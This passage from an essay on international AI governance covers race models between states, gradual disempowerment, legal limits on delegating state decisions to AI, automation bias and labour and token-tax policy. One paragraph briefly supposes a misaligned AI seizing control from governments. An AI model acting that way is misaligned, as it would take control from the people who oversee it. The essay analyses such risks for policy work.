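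*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races may win safely, lose safely or take part in a catastrophe that ruins both. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. It also allows the harm from catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Earlier models often ruled this out by treating defeat by a rival as the worst possible result.

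The same figure shows how little protection partial membership would give. Suppose that three countries race, each with an independent 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39 per cent.

If one country stops, the risk to everyone, including the country that stopped, is still

1 − 0.85² ≈ 28 per cent.

If two countries stop, everyone still faces the 15 per cent risk from the third. A compute agreement therefore needs to include every country that could build a dangerous system.

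An integration agreement could do some good with fewer members. When h is 4, a country no longer gains by automating once both g and c are below h − b, which is 2. Members could reduce g by restricting imports from countries that automate beyond the agreed limit, and reduce c by trading with and defending one another. A group with a large enough common market might be able to keep human judges and officials without losing too much, while the rest of the world replaced them with AI.

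That protection might wear off. Foreign companies run mostly by AI could buy up a restrained country's land or fill its media, so its people would lose influence anyway. If this additional loss is s, a country restraining alone gets −c − s. In the case where h is 7 and neither country needed a treaty, a country whose rival automates does better by automating too if s is above 1. Each country would then restrain only if it trusted the other to do the same.

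Shared danger helps negotiators because a government that fears takeover has a selfish reason to stop. Roussel and colleagues find that when the expected cost of losing control is high enough, both states pause because neither gains from racing. At lower expected costs, they may pause only if each trusts the other, or both may race. In another case, the leading state pauses while the weaker one gambles on overtaking it. A smaller reward for winning and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a pause easier to sustain.

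### Whether rulers want what their citizens need

The two-country model treats a country as a single person who feels both b and h, but governments sign treaties, and most of the people who lose influence are outside government. Some rulers may gain from that loss.

Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that no longer depend on their people to today's rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or similar resources. Such a state can do without its citizens' taxes and use its resource income to buy the loyalty of its elites and army. Revenue from taxing AI companies could have the same effect.

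AI could also give rulers more obedient staff. Human officials sometimes take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders. An AI system that works as its operators intend would do none of this. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the political effects of labour-replacing AI, similarly predicts that such AI will make existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge.

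Whether governments need a treaty, or would sign one, can depend on how much of their citizens' loss they count. Suppose that citizens in both countries lose 7 from automation. If each government counts all of that loss, both restrain without a treaty. If each counts half, h is 3.5, and they need a treaty with penalties. If each counts a fifth, h is 1.4, and both governments prefer automation in both countries to restraint in both. Neither then has any reason to sign, although their citizens end up at −5.

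Even governments that sign an agreement may focus on restricting the wrong uses of AI. A rival's automated factories threaten a government's export industries, so it has a reason to inspect them. It has much less reason to care whether the rival has automated its riot police, because that harms only the rival's citizens. Yet automating the police may weaken people's political influence more than automating any number of factories. Human rights treaties have a similar weakness, because the victims of a violation usually live under the government that committed it.

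A misaligned AI that seized control would take it from presidents and generals too, so rulers would have the same reason as citizens to fear it. A treaty against AI takeover can therefore rely partly on the signatories' instinct for self-preservation.

Leaders who need votes, taxes and recruits take more of their citizens' losses into account than leaders who don't. If AI gradually removes those needs, the best time to negotiate an agreement on AI integration may be before most people have felt much harm, because by the time the harm is obvious, citizens might have less power to make their governments act. Democracies could also let citizens or unions bring violations before an outside body, though governments would have to agree to this while drafting the treaty.

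### People who own the machines

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* assumes, as Tyler Cowen does, that humans would go on owning the AI systems. They would receive income from companies, land and chips even if nobody earned wages, and they could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition among endless copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. A government could also give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that they would not depend on the state each year.

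Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that owning capital is a weak defence against disempowerment. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, which should have put them in an ideal position to profit from factories and railways. Within one or two centuries they had lost most of their power. The most valuable capital took new forms, and much of the growth went to newcomers whom outside investors could not easily identify. Investors also had little control over the managers who ran the businesses. Countries where aristocrats kept control often failed to industrialise fully, and other countries overtook them.

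Small losses add up. If newcomers capture 1 per cent of the value in each round of investment, the original owners' share after n rounds is

0.99ⁿ,

which falls below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that incumbents in real economies probably keep less than half. If they keep exactly half each time, they have about 3 per cent left after five rounds. People could still live much better than they do now, because they would own a shrinking share of a rapidly growing economy.

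The historical comparison is open to challenge. In a LessWrong discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived. Another reader asked what would have happened if the aristocrats had owned a share of the capital and the same share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. That would be closer to the situation of people with obedient AI systems as capable as any others.

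This last objection seems strong, because the industrialists who displaced the landowners wanted to get rich themselves, whereas an obedient AI would hand its profits to its owner. Millidge's dilution requires AI systems that keep what they earn. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build such systems, though companies might gradually end up doing so by granting AI more autonomy. A human control requirement could prevent this, which is one reason Millidge thinks such rules could be very effective.

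Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in reply to the essay that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. People who live on investments or redistribution need that state's goodwill more than workers do, because a worker who loses savings can still earn a wage. Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership or office guarantees control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how it is spent. Another reader objected that British monarchs did not lose their power without a struggle. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, opponents overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James.

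If alignment goes well, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* probably makes the stronger argument about ownership, but only on whether everyone would lose power. The essay says that power could still become extremely concentrated, and puts this at about ten times as likely as all people losing power despite aligned AI. This is discouraging for an integration agreement, because the leaders and owners who kept their power would be the people whose consent a treaty needs, and they would have the least to gain from it.

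The essay also argues that leaders could coordinate if they wanted to, because few countries and companies are at the frontier, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI advisers would, as Duvenaud also hopes, warn them of any approaching disaster. One of the paper's authors answered that cooperation creates a bargaining problem, because there is no obviously correct way to divide the benefits. The essay itself says that one country's AI might have to inspect the code and training data of another's before it could trust its promises, and that the other country would refuse for fear of giving away secrets.

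The repeated version of the two-country model somewhat supports the essay's optimism, as long as violations are discovered soon enough. But it also assumes that leaders count most of their citizens' losses. When fewer people have to agree, they can more easily reach a deal that leaves everyone else out.

The essay's last objection is that governments can deal with gradual harm when it appears, with better evidence and better AI to help them. Waiting is sensible for problems that get easier to fix with time, but it is risky here because retraining people for a lost profession takes years, and citizens may by then have less influence over the government that has to act.

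### Backlash and national law

Jedlička doubts that countries would follow one another so readily. The European Union has long regulated markets and protected workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy. Either could limit the effects of AI at home for its own reasons, so Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. Resistance within a country could also be strong. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting success, but many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise.

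In the two-country model, this kind of resistance raises the h a government feels. If strikes and lost elections raise h from 4 to 5.5, a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and countries that could not have kept a mere promise now need only credible checks. Enough resistance in both countries would make a treaty unnecessary, but if only one country faced it, that country would restrain alone and lose c.

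Comparing countries also doesn't establish how large c is. For decades, Western Europe has had shorter working hours and stronger job protection than the United States and has remained rich, which suggests that countries can afford some expensive rules without an international agreement. But those rules raised the cost of labour that every country still needed. A rule that keeps people in jobs that AI can do for a twentieth of the price could cost far more.

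Some people conclude from such differences that national law is enough. Chatham House's point about American regulation would apply here too, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* lists the power to regulate companies as a reason for optimism. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when politicians describe AI as a race, they weaken rules at home and make only cautious commitments abroad. The paper treats the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, as a minimal pledge that bound them only to meet again. The G7's later reporting scheme was voluntary so that no country would have to hold back its own industry.

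The paper's evidence supports the claim that competition weakens national rules, but it also suggests that competition would weaken a treaty. Governments that won't accept a burdensome rule at home may also reject it from an international body. A treaty improves on national law only if it changes governments' incentives, for example by assuring each government that its rivals bear the same burden or by penalising those that don't.

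How much an international agreement needs to change countries' incentives depends on the activity. A family court with human judges loses no cases to courts abroad, and a primary school that keeps its teachers doesn't lose its pupils to another country. Parliaments could protect such jobs by national law with little risk to their country's international position, although they would have to pay for them. Exporters, banks and software companies face foreign competitors, and heavy taxes on AI may drive it elsewhere. For armed forces, restraint that rivals don't match could mean losing a war.

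## Limits on handing state functions to AI

Family courts and benefits offices face little foreign competition, so an international rule limiting AI in them would have a different purpose from one for exporters. It would bind governments that might want staff who never refuse an order, so it would be closer to a human rights treaty than to an arms control treaty.

### Which functions, and how much AI does

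Some state functions depend on officials who can refuse to cooperate. Their ability to refuse is part of the leverage people have over a state that needs them. Other functions let people challenge what the state has done. The last column of the table shows whether the European Union's AI Act lists each function as a "high-risk" use, which requires human oversight.

| Function | What people could lose if AI did it | High-risk under the AI Act? |
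|---|---|---|
| Tax collection | Officials who may refuse to pursue a government's opponents | Mostly no |
| Benefits | Someone to persuade when a claim goes wrong | Yes |
| Policing | Officers who may refuse to break up a protest | Several uses |
| Courts | A check on all the other functions | Yes, for help with facts and law |
| Drafting of law | Control over the rules that officials apply | No |
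| Advice to ministers | Independent judgement about which options a minister sees | No |

Courts probably deserve protection first, although benefits would become far more important if most people came to live on a state income, as in Duvenaud's scenario. Someone wronged by an automated tax office can still go to a judge, but that helps little if the judge relies on a similar system.

One simple way to classify AI's role in a decision is by what happens if no official acts. When AI advises, nothing takes effect until an official acts. When AI decides subject to review, its decision stands unless somebody objects. When it decides alone, no official is responsible for checking the decision, and the person affected can only appeal afterwards. German tax offices have been allowed to work this way since 2017, mostly with conventional software. They can issue an assessment entirely by computer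 unless something in the file calls for an official.

A system can move from advising to deciding without any change to its software, as in the earlier example, where the benefits office stopped reviewing the drafts.

### Albania's minister and the Emirates' timetable

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet. It had started that January as a chatbot on the government's services portal. Rama promised that decisions on public tenders would move from the ministries "into the hands of Diella" (bne IntelliNews, *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*). A week later an avatar in traditional dress told parliament that it was "not here to replace people" (Semini 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

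DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the presidential decree on the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". A month after the announcement, an IT specialist called the system "just a chatbot", and DW found no evidence that it decided anything.

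Whoever builds and runs such a system could still gain the discretion that ministries lose. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Rama continued to promote the project, telling the UN General Assembly that month that Diella was meant to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The government also plans 83 AI assistants for members of parliament by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* says they would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest replies during debates.

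The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to go further. In April 2026 the government announced that within two years it would move half of its sectors and services to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that ministers and directors general will be assessed on how quickly they make the change, which would presumably count against those who require staff to read every file.

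In May the cabinet approved a first package of services and a training programme for 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each ministry must form a team to set targets and measure progress. Neither announcement names a decision that has to stay with a person or explains how to count half of a government. If renewing a parking permit and revoking a residence visa each count as one service, the government could meet the target in ways that affect people's rights very little or a great deal.

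The UAE had already approved an AI system for developing laws, and an office to run it, in April 2025. The Tribune's *UAE Cabinet approves launch of first integrated regulatory intelligence ecosystem*, which carries the state news agency's text, says the system will speed up research, drafting, evaluation and enactment by up to 70 per cent. BSA Law's *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* describes people as the final arbiter. But if a law that used to take ten months now takes three, they have less than a third of the time to review it.

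Both governments boast of being first in the world. Ministries' leaders compete for prestige, which could make restraint harder than one might expect of institutions that do not compete for customers.

### Forms a rule could take

A treaty could reserve certain functions for people, as Germany's Administrative Procedure Act does to a limited extent. Under the Act, an agency may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. The rule is simple, but it covers only fully automated decisions, so officials can still use any amount of AI advice.

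In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes to close that gap for the most important choices by requiring people to deliberate without an AI recommendation. Sahoo accepts that this would be slow and sometimes inefficient, but argues that institutions lose the ability to deliberate when they stop practising. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a minister could privately consult an AI on a phone.

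A requirement for human control is weaker and more flexible than a ban, since AI can still do most of the work. Governments like such rules because they can adopt an AI system while keeping a human official involved. In a 2022 survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the researcher Ben Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. He proposes that agencies show that oversight works before they adopt a system.

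A right to a human decision lets the person affected choose whether an official decides their case. It costs little because few people will use it, but this also means it protects mainly those who know their rights. It works poorly if the official sees the system's proposal before opening the file. The rule could require the official to decide first and then compare the decision with the proposal.

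Sahoo has a more general objection to relying on rights to contest decisions. Such rights depend on people who maintain the records, understand the system and have standing to challenge it, and these conditions weaken as AI takes over. A right that works well in the first year might be a formality by the tenth. This is an argument for staffing floors, which would require an agency to keep a minimum number of qualified people for its caseload. A floor is easy to check against a payroll, but the agency could meet it with people who have no authority to change anything.

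Lawmakers could also put an expiry date on each delegation, so that a ministry's power to use AI for, say, visa decisions lapsed after three years unless parliament renewed it. Renewal can become routine. The US Congress repeatedly extended the temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, although some lapsed in 2020. Parliament also has no real choice about renewal if no staff are left who can do the work without AI, so an expiry date makes most sense together with a minimum staffing requirement.

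### What binding law requires

The oldest of the main rules is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for state functions, because governments can pass such laws for themselves. Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a company that lost a tender to an automated decision could not rely on it.

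The rule's scope depends on the meaning of "solely". European data protection authorities have advised that token human review doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. The same reasoning could presumably apply when a benefits official draws strongly on a refusal proposed by an AI system.

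Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act also requires agencies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

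DW wrote that under the act a human decision-maker must sign off on every algorithm that influences public administration. The act requires less than that. It covers listed uses, and public procurement is not among them, so the job Rama promised to Diella could escape the oversight rules even if Albania joined the EU. Nor does Article 14 generally require a signature on each decision. (It comes closest with remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match.)

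These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but that July the EU adopted amendments that delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. The UAE's deadline for converting half its government falls about four months later.

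The only binding treaty that deals broadly with AI in government is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Parties must provide procedural safeguards, a process for managing risks, and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected. They must also protect judicial independence and the separation of powers from being undermined by AI, but the convention doesn't require any decision to be made by a person.

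The convention is also not in force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. Albania signed in June 2026. China and the UAE are not listed.

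When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The delay to the act's high-risk rules therefore weakens that commitment too.

All three laws have exceptions for national security. The GDPR does not cover it, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The convention lets a party exclude activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. SecurityWeek quotes the lawyer Francesca Fanucci, who calls the convention's principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats", and observes that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as national security. A government could, for example, describe surveillance of protesters this way.

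### A refusal that satisfies the text

Suppose that a national agency receives 400,000 disability claims a year and that reading a file properly takes 25 minutes. That is about 167,000 hours of work, or 111 officials at 1,500 hours each. The agency buys an AI system that reads the files and proposes decisions, and keeps 20 officials to make them. Each claim now gets

20 × 1,500 × 60 ÷ 400,000 = 4.5 minutes.

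Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for disability benefits. An AI system proposes refusing her because a medical form says she can sit for six hours. A letter on page 40 of the file says she can do so only on strong painkillers. The official sees a half-page summary that leaves out the letter, with buttons to approve or change the proposal. The official, who would have to write a justification and get a supervisor's signature to change it, approves the refusal.

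This formally meets every requirement. A person with authority made the decision, so it was not based solely on automated processing. The system has an override button, and the official has taken a course on automation bias. The agency notified the applicant that it uses AI, and she can appeal. The paperwork would look the same even if the official approved every proposal for a year.

She might win with the SCHUFA argument, but she would have to show that officials draw strongly on the proposals, and the evidence for that is in thousands of other people's files. Her own file shows only that one official agreed with one proposal, which could well have been right. An appeal might restore her benefit without revealing anything about the agency. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), the legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing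 decisions in court still assume that officials are human. A court asks for the official's reasons, but the system can write excellent reasons for any decision.

### How often people correct a machine

The approving official in this example is not unusually lazy. In an experiment published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so even they gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where human review was most needed.

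Studies of public decisions are less clear. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. They found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm's prediction than to the same prediction from a human expert. This is good evidence against the idea that officials find computers uniquely persuasive. It is less reassuring about oversight, because people who defer equally to both may still miss the mistakes of either. The civil servants also took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, partly using an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, so they may have been more alert than usual.

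From 2014, Polish job centres used a simple scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but early figures showed that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. A system based on a short questionnaire was unlikely to be right more than 99 times in 100, so clerks probably accepted some wrong results. The low rate doesn't prove that they were careless, since the scores could have been right.

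### Signs of real control

The override rate is the obvious thing to measure, but it can mislead in both directions. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 per cent of files. A careful official who catches 60 per cent of the errors, and mistakenly changes 1 per cent of the sound proposals, has an override rate of

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 4 per cent.

An official who changes every twenty-fifth file without reading any has the same rate of changes, but corrects only 4 per cent of the errors. An agency that had to report a minimum rate could meet it this way, or by setting the system to propose some obvious mistakes for staff to fix. A low rate might only mean that the system makes few errors.

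Auditors could tell the two officials apart by slipping 50 files with known mistakes into the queue. The careful official would be expected to catch 30, and the other 2. Auditors could also have a second group of officials decide a sample of files without seeing the system's proposals. If that group disagreed with the system in 12 per cent of files while the regular staff overrode it in 1 per cent, the proposals would evidently be influencing the staff's decisions. Agencies could defeat both tests by warning staff when an audit was coming, or by letting the second group consult another AI system.

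Time per decision is easier to collect, because the software records when an official opens and closes a file. A median of 40 seconds for a 60-page file is strong evidence that officials are not reading the files properly. A median of 25 minutes is weaker evidence that they are, since anyone can leave a file open during lunch. The comparison of caseload with payroll, as in the disability example, is harder to manipulate, because twenty officials cannot properly read 400,000 files.

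The most informative test may be whether an agency can still work without the system. It could switch the AI off for two weeks a year and measure the backlog and the errors. There is some evidence that skills fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of cases before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. An agency could cheat on the test by holding it in a quiet month or hiring back retired staff, though rehiring would at least show that people who can do the job still exist.

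### Inspectors, peers and courts

Control over a decision leaves none of the physical traces that large groups of chips do. To check whether officials still decide benefits claims, a foreign inspector would have to know the language and the benefits law, read confidential medical files, and judge whether an official had thought hard enough. The work happens in thousands of offices, and no particular rate of overriding the software would prove a violation, because officials may rarely override it simply because it works well.

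The problem gets worse at higher levels of government. A government might let foreigners audit anonymised disability claims, but it would not show them the advice its finance minister received before a budget. An international rule on using AI to advise ministers or draft laws would probably have to rely on disclosure, such as a public note on how much of a bill AI wrote.

Other governments also have little reason to look for violations that harm only another country's citizens, so the applicants have the strongest motive to complain.

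Peer review suits this kind of rule better than surprise inspections. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, sends experts from several countries to examine each member. They grade separately whether a country has the required laws and whether those laws work, and a bad result can put the country on a public list that makes banks wary of it. Reviewers of AI in government could use the same two grades and run the planted-error tests themselves. The convention's Conference of the Parties could develop a similar review, but it can't meet as such until the treaty is in force, and it couldn't rely on banks to put pressure on countries that do badly.

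Courts can act on a single complaint and order an agency to hand over its records, which would solve the warehouse worker's problem of evidence. They can also apply international law directly. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible benefit fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed enough about the system for anyone to check it. A treaty on delegated decisions could build on this by requiring the agency to prove that its officials exercise real control. Missing statistics would then count against the agency rather than the applicant.

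This works only where judges are independent and still decide cases themselves. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposals for checks on AI to liberal democracies with market economies, and leave other kinds of state to a separate inquiry. Elsewhere, outsiders can press for limits only if they have something the government wants. Albania has promised to bring its laws into line with the EU's because it hopes to join, which gives the EU a say in what Diella may decide. The UAE is not applying to join any comparable body.

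## Labour transitions and taxes on AI

Foreign competition can push insurers, unlike ministries, to replace their clerks with AI, because rivals that save on staff can lower their prices. Countries that wanted to protect people's place in the economy would therefore have to agree with one another on how fast employers may replace workers, what governments tax once wages shrink, and what happens to countries that own little AI.

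### Jobs lost so far

The clearest sign of job losses is among people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records from late 2022 to 2025. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 13 to 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, depending on the version of the paper. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The study compares workers within the same firms, which addresses some other explanations, such as a bad year for technology companies, but probably not all.

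Other evidence points to much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out that chatbots had changed pay or hours by more than about 2 per cent on average. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, American employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or less than 5 per cent, though employers choose which reason to give.

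These figures mostly predate the rapid spread of AI agents in 2026, so they are weak evidence of how agents will affect jobs. But they suggest that employers begin by hiring fewer people, which is harder to regulate than dismissals.

### What national rules can slow

China has gone furthest in limiting employers' ability to dismiss workers because AI has replaced them. In December 2025 Beijing's human resources bureau publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and closed his department. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, after a major change in objective circumstances. The arbitrators ruled in the man's favour, holding that adopting AI did not qualify because the company had chosen to do it and could not pass the risk on to its employee. In spring 2026 a Hangzhou court publicised another case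 that the employee won. His company had dismissed him after AI took over his work and he refused a different job at 40 per cent less pay.

Such published cases guide other tribunals without binding them, and the usual remedy is money. Suppose a worker with ten years' service earns 15,000 yuan a month. Ordinary severance is one month's pay per year of service, or 150,000 yuan, and an unlawful dismissal costs double. The extra 150,000 yuan is ten months' wages, so an employer with a very cheap AI replacement recovers it in less than a year. The rulings also do not protect graduates whom the company never hires.

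American measures have mostly aimed to track job losses from automation and AI. Since March 2025 New York has asked employers who file notice of large layoffs whether automation contributed. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require companies to report job losses caused by AI. Meanwhile, the federal tax law of July 2025 permanently allowed businesses to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, which makes automation cheaper. Singapore has concentrated on financial support. Since April 2025 it has paid people who lose their jobs involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months, whether or not AI was the cause.

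A country can probably afford to adopt any of these measures even if other countries don't. Larger measures, such as a limit on the share of its staff that a company may replace with AI each year, would raise costs enough for exporters to care whether other countries had similar rules.

### The eight-hour day

Governments have tried before to restrain employers through international agreements. In 1919 the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and unions negotiate together, adopted its first convention, which limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. A country that shortened its working day alone risked losing orders to countries that didn't, and the convention was meant to remove that risk.

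Several governments ratified the convention on condition that their competitors did too. According to Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, France would be bound only when Germany and Britain had ratified, and Italy only when those two, France, Belgium and Switzerland had. In the terms of the two-country model, these governments were trying to turn a dilemma into an assurance game by making a promise that would not bind them until their rivals made it too. But Britain and Germany never ratified. By 1938 the convention had 18 full ratifications and four conditional ones. Hansard's *Washington Hours Convention* records a minister saying in 1927 that inaction by some states had affected the attitude of others.

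Ratification did not guarantee a shorter day either. Canada ratified in 1935, but two years later its highest court of appeal, in London, struck down the law implementing the convention. When a member of the British Parliament asked which countries had put the limit into law, the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, could name those that had ratified but would not say whether their laws gave effect to the convention (Hansard, 1930). Working hours are much easier to observe than whether a person still makes a decision.

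By 2013, 52 countries had ratified the convention, but the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan still had not. Most countries nevertheless now have a legal limit of 48 hours a week or less, according to the UN Global Compact, the UN's initiative for businesses. The convention may have given unions and legislators a target even where governments refused to ratify it. Practice lags behind the law, though. *Working time and work-life balance around the world*, an ILO survey by Messenger, Bonnet and colleagues, found that over a third of all workers regularly work more than 48 hours a week.

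The precedent is probably too encouraging for AI. Machines made each hour of human work more productive during the twentieth century, so shorter hours became easier to afford. Limits on replacing people with AI would instead cost more as AI improved.

The ILO adopted its newest treaty, Convention 193, on 12 June 2026. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery drivers and data labellers. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026), platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement" if a system suspends their account or withholds their pay.

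The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Bot Populi, a digital policy website, lists Canada, India, Japan and Britain among the governments that abstained. Negotiators ran out of time to finish the recommendation that would have explained how to apply the convention. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, so this one can't bind anybody before mid-2027.

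Many more workplaces use such systems than the treaty covers. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 survey in which 90 per cent of American managers, and an average of 79 per cent in the European countries surveyed, worked at firms with at least one automated management tool. The article suggests using the convention's rights to explanation and review as a benchmark for ordinary employers. Even that would regulate only how employers use software to manage people who still have jobs, so a taxi platform could replace all its drivers with self-driving cars without breaking the convention.

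### A tax on tokens

Most governments depend heavily on taxing work. A formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood shows what happens as wages shrink. If α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable amount of work falls as tax rises, then the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the economy, is

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

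With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent when capital's share of income is 40 per cent. It falls to 26 per cent when that share is 70 per cent, and to under 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes replacing some of the lost revenue with a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens that an AI model processes, paid at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 per cent, the AI company would owe the government $10 on a customer's $100 bill. Companies below a revenue threshold would be exempt, and rates would need to vary by language because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

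The cloud company whose computers run the model would measure usage. It already keeps usage records for billing, and it has less reason to lie than the developer, who could overcharge customers while reporting too few tokens to the tax office. Models also produce reasoning that outsiders never see. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose three stages of checking. The cloud company first tries to verify the count from outside the model. If that fails, it applies a standard rate based on average use of that kind of model, as Norway does with oil. As a last resort, auditors inspect the system that generates the text.

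For now only the last resort would work, because the first two stages are unsolved research problems. The developer and the cloud company can also be the same company, as when Google runs its own models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on such a company, which would then be checking itself.

Some of these measures may be unnecessary. A tax set as a percentage of the bill needs an accurate invoice, which tax offices already know how to check. An exact token count matters mainly for a fixed charge per token. Irwin and colleagues define their tax as a percentage of the bill, but part of their defence applies to a fixed charge. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP because a developer who halved the computing behind a 1,000-token answer would halve a FLOP tax but leave a token tax unchanged. If the price of the answer also halved, however, a 10 per cent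 tax on the bill would halve too.

If the proposal is meant to protect jobs, its largest gap is that it exempts business use. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so an insurer that buys AI to process claims would pay no tax on those tokens.

Taxing the insurer's use of AI at an ordinary rate would hardly change its decision anyway. In the earlier example, a person read each claim for $20 and an AI system did it for $1. A 10 per cent tax would raise the AI system's price to $1.10, and the two would cost the same only at a rate of 1,900 per cent. The tax also wouldn't replace the lost revenue. If the government took 30 per cent of the clerk's $20, it would lose $6 on each claim and get back 10 cents. Most of the money newly available to tax is in the $19 that the insurer saves. A 15 per cent tax on profits would collect $2.85 if the insurer kept all of it, and a general sales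 tax would collect something if competition made the insurer pass it on to customers.

### Where models run and where people use them

Irwin and colleagues would charge the tax where the customer is billed, wherever the computers are. In an invented example, consumers in Argentina spend $1 billion a year on AI that runs in Ireland. The company could move the work to a third country with no AI tax, at an extra cost of $40 million a year.

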